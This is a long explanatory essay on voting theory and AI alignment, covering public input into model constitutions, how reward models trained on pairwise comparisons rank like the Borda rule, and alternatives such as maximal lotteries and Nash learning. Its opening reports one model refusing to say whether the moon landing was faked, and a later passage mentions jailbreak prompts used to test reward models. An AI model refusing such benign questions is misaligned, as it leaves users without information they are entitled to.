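A 22-point lead in harmlessness means raters would prefer that model about 53 per cent of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that the landing happened, while the other model refused to answer. These differences almost certainly come from the texts, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

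### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the winners learned. The Inclusive.AI team let people spread voting tokens over several statements to show how strongly they felt, much as Ephrati and colleagues had done with convenience points for meetings. Participants considered voting methods more democratic and fair when they recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

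Another team, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that opposing groups would both support. All its guidelines for AI assistants, even those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among the US Democrats, Republicans and independents who took part. But in every session a few people strongly opposed restricting what an assistant could answer, and the majority outvoted them. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which is a problem for a company that wants to train a model on a single vote.

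OpenAI set up a team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it published a study of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant was given between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model also ranked the responses by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

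OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. This method loosely resembles Kemeny's rule, but it looks for the text with the fewest disagreements instead of the ranking. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as how participants wanted the model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person can't read the answers of a much larger group.

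OpenAI staff made the final decisions in an internal review, adopting some changes, postponing others, and rejecting others on principle or as infeasible. LLMBase (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, so the reviewers could give the participants' rankings whatever weight they chose.

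### Generative social choice

Both companies relied on staff or a model to turn people's opinions into a text, without any guarantee about whose views the text would represent. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, tried to provide one, with some of their funding coming from OpenAI's grants. They had in mind open-ended questions of the kind that OpenAI and Meta were putting to the public, such as how far an AI assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. Every possible statement on the topic is an alternative, and participants describe their views in their own words. A language model then answers two kinds of query:

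- A discriminative query predicts how highly a given participant would rate a given statement.
- A generative query takes a group of participants and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

Suppose 100 participants need a slate of five statements. The process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating from the participants is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and removes the 20 people who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and continues until the slate has five statements.

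The result satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, which means that 20 people can be assigned to each statement so that no group of 20 or more has a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if all its members would rate one other statement at or above a certain level but rate their assigned statements below that level.

To prove this, suppose a group had such a complaint, and consider the first round in which the process removed any of its members. The whole group was still present, so at least 20 people would have rated its preferred statement at or above the required level. The generative query returns the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest, so all 20 people removed in that round must also have rated their statement at or above that level. At least one of them belongs to the group, which contradicts the complaint.

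The equal assignments stop a small group from taking up too much of the slate. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people who share one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side would include everyone's view but make the two sides look equally common. Equal assignments give the majority's opinion nine tenths of the slate.

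The guarantee assumes perfect answers to the queries, and a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that smaller queries can make the guarantee impossible or impractically slow to achieve. However, their examples require a huge number of statements that each appeal to one set of people and nobody else. If opinions have a simpler structure, random samples of participants are enough. The sample size needed depends on the length of the slate and the complexity of the opinions, but not on the number of participants.

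In August 2024 they tested the process on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They surveyed 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked another 100 people to rate each statement from 0 to 6. Three of the statements favoured abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. In the second group, 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

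Fish and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the highest average rating, which makes the result look slightly better. More importantly, when they simply gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for a slate of five statements, 78 people were in the top two categories, so the language model may explain more of the result than the voting procedure does. They also looked for justified complaints by offering people statements from the other slate. The largest group with a complaint had five members under their process and nine under the simpler one, both well below the 20 that would break the guarantee.

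Boehmer and colleagues later allowed for errors in both queries and proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words, so that, roughly, a tenth of the participants controls a tenth of the words. This applies the idea behind proportional participatory budgeting to text. An earlier pilot by Fish and colleagues had turned hundreds of people's views on chatbot personalisation into five statements, but Boehmer and colleagues regard that implementation as largely a proof of concept.

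### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to write a single statement that a whole group could accept. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick a winner. Participants then rank several of these winners themselves, criticise the one that comes first, and vote again on revised versions.

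An earlier system by Bakker and colleagues had predicted how strongly each person held their preferences, then combined the predictions using formulas that ranged from adding everyone's together to considering only the least satisfied person. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* objects that these formulas require comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, and may reward people who exaggerate. The first objection is an old one of Arrow's, and it became a reason for language-model researchers to use rankings.

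They used the Schulze method because many of the drafts are nearly identical and the method is independent of clones. It counts indirect victories through chains of majorities, and a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. In the 23-voter election from the previous section, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15. B's chain to A through C has a strength of 13, which outweighs A's direct 12 against B. B also beats C directly with 13, while C's chain to B through A has a strength of only 12, so B wins.

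The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and concerned public policy, not rules for AI. In 75 groups, one member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

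Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. In the first main set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on which side to support rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. On average, 29 per cent of the members of a divided group were in the minority. In an analysis of the wording, minority views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticisms. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

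Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people, recruited by the Sortition Foundation. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's approval of the statements. The simulated election includes both the predictions and the voting rule, so this result doesn't establish that the Schulze method works better than Borda would. The predictions also need to be about equally accurate for everyone. If the model misunderstands people who write non-standard English, the effect is similar to miscounting their ballots, and no voting rule can correct that.

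### Who takes part, who sets the agenda and who decides

The organisers accept most of the criticism about who takes part. Anthropic's participants were American, and OpenAI's had to read English. The teams OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with little internet access. Huang and colleagues recommend spending more time teaching communities that have had little contact with AI, instead of screening them out.

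A harder problem is that the companies set the agenda. Huang and colleagues argue that their 21 opening statements can't have mattered much among 275, which is plausible for the wording of individual principles. But participants could only propose rules for a chatbot that Anthropic had already decided to build. In OpenAI's study, the company chose the prompts and wrote the rubrics, though participants could add their own. OpenAI says specific examples gave it more detailed reasons than comments on the whole document would have, and accepts that its choice of prompts shaped the answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that some questions, such as whether AI should identify bombing targets, belong to legislatures, treaties and the public. On this view, a very thorough company document does harm by making open political questions look settled.

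Others object to letting software do the deliberating. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* praises the statistics in the Habermas Machine study but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet lose the chance to build such relationships. They also acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, and recommend using it only within a larger process with carefully chosen participants. Fish and colleagues suggest checking their own system by having people vote on the final slate alongside statements that participants wrote, and rejecting the slate if any of those statements reveals a justified complaint.

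None of the companies promised to follow the results. Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024) raised this issue about the grants, and VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* asked whether they were mainly publicity. OpenAI defends its internal review on the grounds that the study recorded individual preferences on specific prompts, and that participants did not necessarily consider wider risks such as mass political persuasion. That is a good reason for expert review, but it doesn't explain why all the experts should answer to the company. OpenAI itself says that a largely automated process may not be legitimate enough, and that public input is less likely to change its highest-level rules. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

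In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models on the document and on examples the models generate from it, and that customers can report responses that don't fit it. Anthropic told Fortune that models need to understand the reasons for their rules, so the new document explains them at length. The public could vote on the 2023 principles one at a time, but a long, connected argument is much harder to write by vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* summarises the document's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides", and points out that the document ranks Anthropic above the businesses and individuals who use its models.

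## The voting rule inside reward learning

People who write a constitution knowingly choose between conflicting views. Engineers who fit a reward model to annotators' comparisons also make such a choice, through the formula they use to fit the scores. In the idealised case mentioned earlier, that formula ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule.

### The loss that trains a reward model

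A reward model gives each response *x* to a prompt a score *r*(*x*). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers *x* to *y* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. It does this by minimising a loss, to which each comparison adds:

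log(1 + exp(*r*(loser) − *r*(winner)))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the response the annotator chose scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The formula does not depend on who the annotator was, so when two people disagree about a pair, their labels push the scores in opposite directions.

### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose that, for a single prompt, developers know what share of annotators prefers each response to every other, weight every pair equally, and use a reward model that can give each response any score. Then the scores that minimise the loss rank the responses in the same order as the Borda rule.

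To prove this, write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the share of annotators who prefer *x* to *y*. If *r*(*x*) rises slightly, the loss from the comparison with *y* changes in proportion to P(*x* over *y*) − *p*(*x*, *y*), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these changes cancel out, so for every response *x*:

sum of P(*x* over *y*) = sum of *p*(*x*, *y*), over all other responses *y*

The right-hand side is *x*'s Borda score divided by the number of annotators, because *x* gets a Borda point each time an annotator ranks it above another response.

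The last step is to show that a larger sum means a higher score. Adding one half to both sides, as if each response also faced itself, makes the left-hand side the total win rate that the model predicts for a response with score *r*(*x*) against the whole list. The list is the same for every response, and a higher score raises every predicted win rate, so this total rises with the score. The response with more Borda points therefore has the higher score. The proof still works if developers add the usual penalty on large scores, because the penalty only adds another term that rises with the score.

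Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the players had true strengths that explained the results. Under that assumption, Borda and majority voting agree, since the strongest player is the favourite in every match. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly the form above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF, where annotators may want different things.

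### Five voters as annotators

In the five-voter profile from the first section, three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. If they were annotators, 60 per cent would prefer A to B, 60 per cent A to C, and all of them B to C. Only differences between scores matter, so C's score can be set to 0. Solving the equations then gives A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55, so B gets the highest reward even though most annotators rank A first.

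| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. The fitted scores match each response's average win rate (60 per cent for A, 70 for B and 20 for C) but not the individual comparisons, and they reverse the majority between A and B. If the language model starts by giving the three responses equally often and the training strength *β* is again 10, it ends up giving B more than 95 per cent of the time. Without C, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same profile with colours, and RLHF favours red although three of the five people like blue best.

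Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people, though critics say this rewards blandness. But the reward model can also favour a response over one that most people prefer and that has a higher total value. In an example adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value B at 3, and the other 10 per cent, all of whom value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet B gets the highest reward because its average win rate is 65 per cent and A's is 60.

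Siththaranjan and colleagues show when this problem disappears. If people's opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, the reward model ranks responses by average value. This may be roughly true of careless mistakes, but not when a subject matters much more to some people than to others. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave it out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

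No formula can recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose all annotators value response A at 0, while half value response B at 3 and half value it at −1, so B's average is 1. If the two halves instead valued B at 1 and −3, its average would be −1. Half the annotators prefer B in both cases, so their choices can't show which response is better on average. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data.

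Because the fit follows Borda, annotators can also gain by lying. If a fifth of them falsely marked C above B in the five-voter example, A and B would tie, as they did when one of the five voters submitted a false ballot.

### Paraphrases as clones

B and C are clones in the voting theorists' sense, but a language model produces much closer copies. It can word the same answer in dozens of ways, and annotators may hardly care which one they see. Procaccia and colleagues call two responses approximate clones if they are close under some distance measure and every annotator values them almost equally. B and C are not approximate clones, because everyone prefers B to C.

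Paraphrases can still change which response gets the highest reward. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators still prefer A to each of the others, but only 75 per cent prefer B to C. The developers then add a paraphrase of C that annotators like exactly as much as the original.

| Average win rate | Before | After adding the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| C | 32.5% | 38.3% |

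B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind and the new response is no better than the worst existing one. B gains because it beats C by a wider margin than A does, and that margin now counts twice.

The same thing happens if a model produces some answers more often than others. In Halpern and colleagues' general version of the theorem, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, so the score depends on how often the model generates each kind of answer. In the five-voter example, B gets the highest reward if more than a fifth of the generated responses are versions of C, and A gets it if fewer are. Developers can easily remove exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

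Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning isn't robust to approximate clones, and propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in space using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

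In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy appears a tenth of the square's width to its left, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, so the other two responses lose little. In the example with the paraphrase of C, the two versions would share C's old weight, and A would lead again.

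Procaccia and colleagues prove that reweighting makes the scores robust, provided that annotators' values change only gradually with the distance between responses. The choice of distance therefore matters. "Take this medicine with food" and "Take this medicine without food" differ by a few letters, and an embedding that placed them close together would treat opposite advice as nearly the same answer. The weights also depend on which space the developers choose. A strange response far from all the others can get a large weight, even if the model rarely produces anything like it. Reweighting also doesn't restore A's lead in the five-voter example, even if B and C share a single weight equally.

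Procaccia and colleagues tested the method with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, it gave art the highest. With reweighting, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers designed the experiment to show the effect, and they note that ordinary answers to such a prompt might be more balanced. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

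### Majority labels

Developers sometimes ask several annotators to compare the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used such labels, treating the size of the majority as noise. With these labels, every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of head-to-head contests it wins, and the reward model ranks responses by the Copeland rule instead. In the five-voter example, A therefore gets the highest reward.

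A also keeps its lead no matter how many paraphrases of C the developers add, because it beats all of them. Copeland is still sensitive to clones when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie, but adding a copy of C gives B a second win and A a second loss.

The drawback is that a 51 per cent majority now counts as much as a unanimous vote. When the majority labels contain no cycle, the loss also keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so the scores stay finite only if training penalises large scores or stops early.

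Pairwise win rates are enough to compute Borda, Copeland or Kemeny, but not every voting rule. Suppose one annotator ranks B over A over C and another ranks C over A over B. Every comparison is split evenly, just as it would be if they ranked A over B over C and C over B over A. Plurality gives A no votes in the first case and one in the second, so it can't be computed from win rates alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position, only Borda can be.

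An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, point out that the Bradley–Terry loss follows the majority when it has only one pair to fit. The best gap between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds, so the response most people prefer scores higher. The Borda effect appears only when one set of scores has to fit many pairs. An and colleagues propose other losses that aim to reproduce Copeland or Kemeny directly from individual votes. In their Copeland version, the penalty for a wrong prediction levels off as the gap between the scores grows. They prove that this loss gives the right direction for any single pair. When it has to fit many pairs at once, however, a penalty that levels off completely only counts the votes that disagree with the ranking, and minimising that count is Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's.

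### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single annotator labels each comparison, which offers a defence of the ordinary method. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, RLHF then also selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Having one label per pair makes every recorded win rate 0 or 1, as majority labels would.

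The condition about labels is realistic. Procaccia and colleagues note that in practice a language model often generates a new pair of responses each time an annotator gives a preference. But with one label per pair, the majority label is just one annotator's preference. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs in the five-voter example. B wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time and A wins both of its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, although A is the Condorcet winner among the annotators. Otherwise the labels form a cycle.

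A real reward model also doesn't treat each pair separately. It has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it learns from features that many responses share. If thousands of prompts each produce an answer like A and an answer like B, about 60 per cent of the labels will favour the first kind. The model then in effect learns a win rate of 0.6 again, which brings back the conditions for Borda. The Paris experiment supports this view, because each response appeared in only one comparison, yet near-copies still changed which topic scored highest. The defence therefore seems sound for isolated pairs but weak for models that generalise. Generalising can also make a reward model with limited flexibility score a response below one that every annotator likes less.

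### Learning a range of scores

Majority labels leave out disagreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted the reward model to detect it. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or how they understood the instructions. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number.

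In one version, the model predicts a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each response, and assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that an annotator prefers *x* to *y* is the chance that a score drawn from *x*'s distribution is higher than one drawn from *y*'s:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²))

Another version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, a wide range is meant to indicate disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as annotators make more comparisons.

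The first test used simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued a response at its number. From 0.8 upwards, a response's value was twice its number half the time and zero the other half, so its average value was still its number. Ordinary reward learning closely followed the Borda score, which gives the same score to a response with an average value of 0.9 as to one with a value of 0.4. The new method correctly gave wide ranges of values to the responses above 0.8.

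The main experiment used comparisons that Anthropic had collected. In half of them, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. Reward models could predict from the type of prompt which criterion people had used, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time.

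They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched people's judgments of which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
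|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge a response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of scores instead of its average score. One prompt asked for an encyclopaedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher average score than a refusal, but also a wider range, because it was both helpful and harmful. The refusal therefore won under the cautious rule. When the new models used average scores, they did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one, so the improvement comes entirely from the cautious rule.

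The method could also detect that the data mixed two questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation version, this share was 89 per cent on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the mixture. For the ten-score version, the shares on the same three datasets were 63, 53 and 41 per cent.

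These results concern two labelling instructions, with a language model supplying half the labels. They don't show how well the method would detect disagreements between real people who received the same instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. The cautious rule is a way of combining preferences, and it gives people who strongly dislike a response a near-veto. That is useful when the response explains how to commit a crime. On a contested political question, the rule could favour whichever answer offends the fewest people, even if most annotators would prefer a clearer one.

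## Replacing the rule: lotteries, minority protection and other methods

Distributional preference learning keeps a single reward model but changes what it records. Other proposals change the voting rule by dropping the reward model, training several, or fitting one with a different formula. Some follow the majority more closely than standard RLHF does, while others are designed to give weight to smaller groups.

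### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin of A over B is the number of voters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. In the five-voter profile, three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, which gives these margins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
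|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose two players each secretly name an alternative. The first player finds the row for their own choice and the column for the other's, and receives that amount from the second player, or pays it if the number is negative. This is a zero-sum game, because one player wins exactly what the other loses. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the other player names. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities of choosing A, B and C, it has to meet three conditions:

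- against A: −*b* − *c* ≥ 0
- against B: *a* − 5*c* ≥ 0
- against C: *a* + 5*b* ≥ 0

The probabilities must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. Together these conditions form a linear programme, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Here the first condition holds only if *b* and *c* are both zero, so A gets all the probability, as a Condorcet winner always does.

In the three-voter majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1. The conditions become *c* ≥ *b*, *a* ≥ *c* and *b* ≥ *a*, so each alternative gets probability 1/3. The probabilities are unequal in Conitzer and colleagues' 23-voter election because the margins differ: A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 7/11, A gets 3/11, and C, the Borda winner, gets 1/11.

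The lottery therefore differs from an ordinary Condorcet method only when there is no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank three alternatives at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. With a very large electorate the figure is about 9 per cent, and the chance of no Condorcet winner rises towards 100 per cent as the number of alternatives grows. A language model can give a vast number of responses, but people's opinions of them are far from random, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the model would face a cycle.

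Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it in 1984. In 2020 Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showed that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the method returns probabilities instead of a ranking and the independence condition is weaker. In the majority cycle, removing C raises A's probability from 1/3 to 1, even though nobody changes their ranking of A and B. But removing an alternative that had no chance of winning never changes the lottery.

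Voters can still gain by lying. In the majority cycle, suppose the voter who ranks A over B over C values them at 10, 9 and 0. An honest ballot gives this voter 6.3 on average. Reporting B over A over C makes B the Condorcet winner, which gives the voter 9 for certain.

### Nash learning

A language model already draws each response from a probability distribution, so a lottery is less of a change for it than for a town, which might object to choosing its mayor at random. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a way of training a language model without a reward model. They first train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent a majority cycle because it doesn't give each response a single score. They then look for a language model whose responses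 people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between language models. For a single prompt, and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery.

A preference model should also depend less on which responses the developers collected. In the five-voter example, adding versions of C can change how a reward model ranks A and B, but an accurate preference model still predicts that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B.

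Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. Two players who keep adjusting to each other can cycle, so that only the average of all their past versions approaches the equilibrium, and storing many versions of a large model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues developed an algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the current model trains against a blend of itself and the starting model. They proved that in an idealised setting the latest version approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, so the earlier versions need not be stored.

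Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version gave the starting model a weight of one eighth in the blend, and the judge preferred its summaries to those of standard RLHF 60 per cent of the time. With a weight of three quarters, this fell to 28 per cent. They say they did not intend to show that either method is better, since each depends on the quality of a different learned model.

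Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) simplified the training in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having a single model play against itself. They proved that a second model is unnecessary because the game is symmetric, and two identical copies facing the same payoffs would make the same changes at every step. In practice the model produces several outputs, a judge compares each pair, and each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

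Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on language. When a single reward explained all the preferences, it needed less data than a method that used a reward model. When they combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, their method found the right mixture of behaviours, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour.

Swamy and colleagues had already credited Kreweras and Fishburn with the underlying idea. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues, then stated the connection between Nash learning and maximal lotteries as a theorem and defended the method with arguments from voting theory. In their experiments, they asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population and trained one copy of the model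 with standard RLHF and another with Swamy and colleagues' method.

| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five-voter profile (A blue, B red, C green) | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same voters without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Majority cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory. But the experiments used one prompt and three one-word answers, so they mainly confirm that the training computes the intended rule. They don't test whether a preference model can learn what people think of long answers to unfamiliar questions.

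Maximal lotteries also don't protect minorities in general. Swamy and colleagues object to reward models partly because, when a population is evenly split between two responses, a tiny error can lead the model to choose one of them almost every time. With a 51 to 49 split, a maximal lottery does the same, giving the more popular response all the probability. The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this, as it does in standard RLHF.

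### How much value a rule can lose

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much total utility a voting rule can lose because it uses only rankings. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang applied it to language models in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They assume that each person gives each response a value between 0 and 1 and makes random errors when comparing responses. The errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by a number *η*. The higher *η* is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. At 0 they choose at random, and at 4.6 someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99 per cent of the time.

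These errors make the problem easier, because people make more of them when they care less, so the results contain some information about strength of preference. In the classical theory behind RoboVote, voters make no errors, and the worst-case loss grows with the number of options. Here Nash learning has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of responses. For large *η*, the limits are approximately:

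| | No limit on changing the model | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Between *η* and *η*²/4 | Can grow exponentially with *η* |
| Nash learning | *η*/2 | *η*/2 |

At an *η* of 4.6, the exact formula for Nash learning gives a distortion of 2.34, so the average value is at least 43 per cent of the best achievable. If there is no limit on how far training can change the model, standard RLHF is guaranteed to have a distortion of at most 5.5.

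No rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose about 19 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. When *η* is 4.6, each comparison splits almost evenly, so the data don't reveal which response is special. Yet its average value is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other. With several comparisons per person, the pattern of answers might identify the minority, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to a broad class of rules that includes Borda and maximal lotteries.

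Standard RLHF can do much worse when the comparisons don't resemble what the model produces. Suppose people value three responses as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 per cent of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 per cent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, which easily beats both X and Y. Y wins 4.9 per cent of its comparisons with Z, thanks to its few strong supporters, while X wins 4.4 per cent, so the reward model scores Y above X. This is harmless if the language model can learn to give Z. But if the starting model almost never produces Z and has to stay close to its old behaviour, training favours Y over X, although X's average value is nearly five times as high. Nash learning compares X and Y directly and chooses X, which people prefer to Y 69 per cent of the time.

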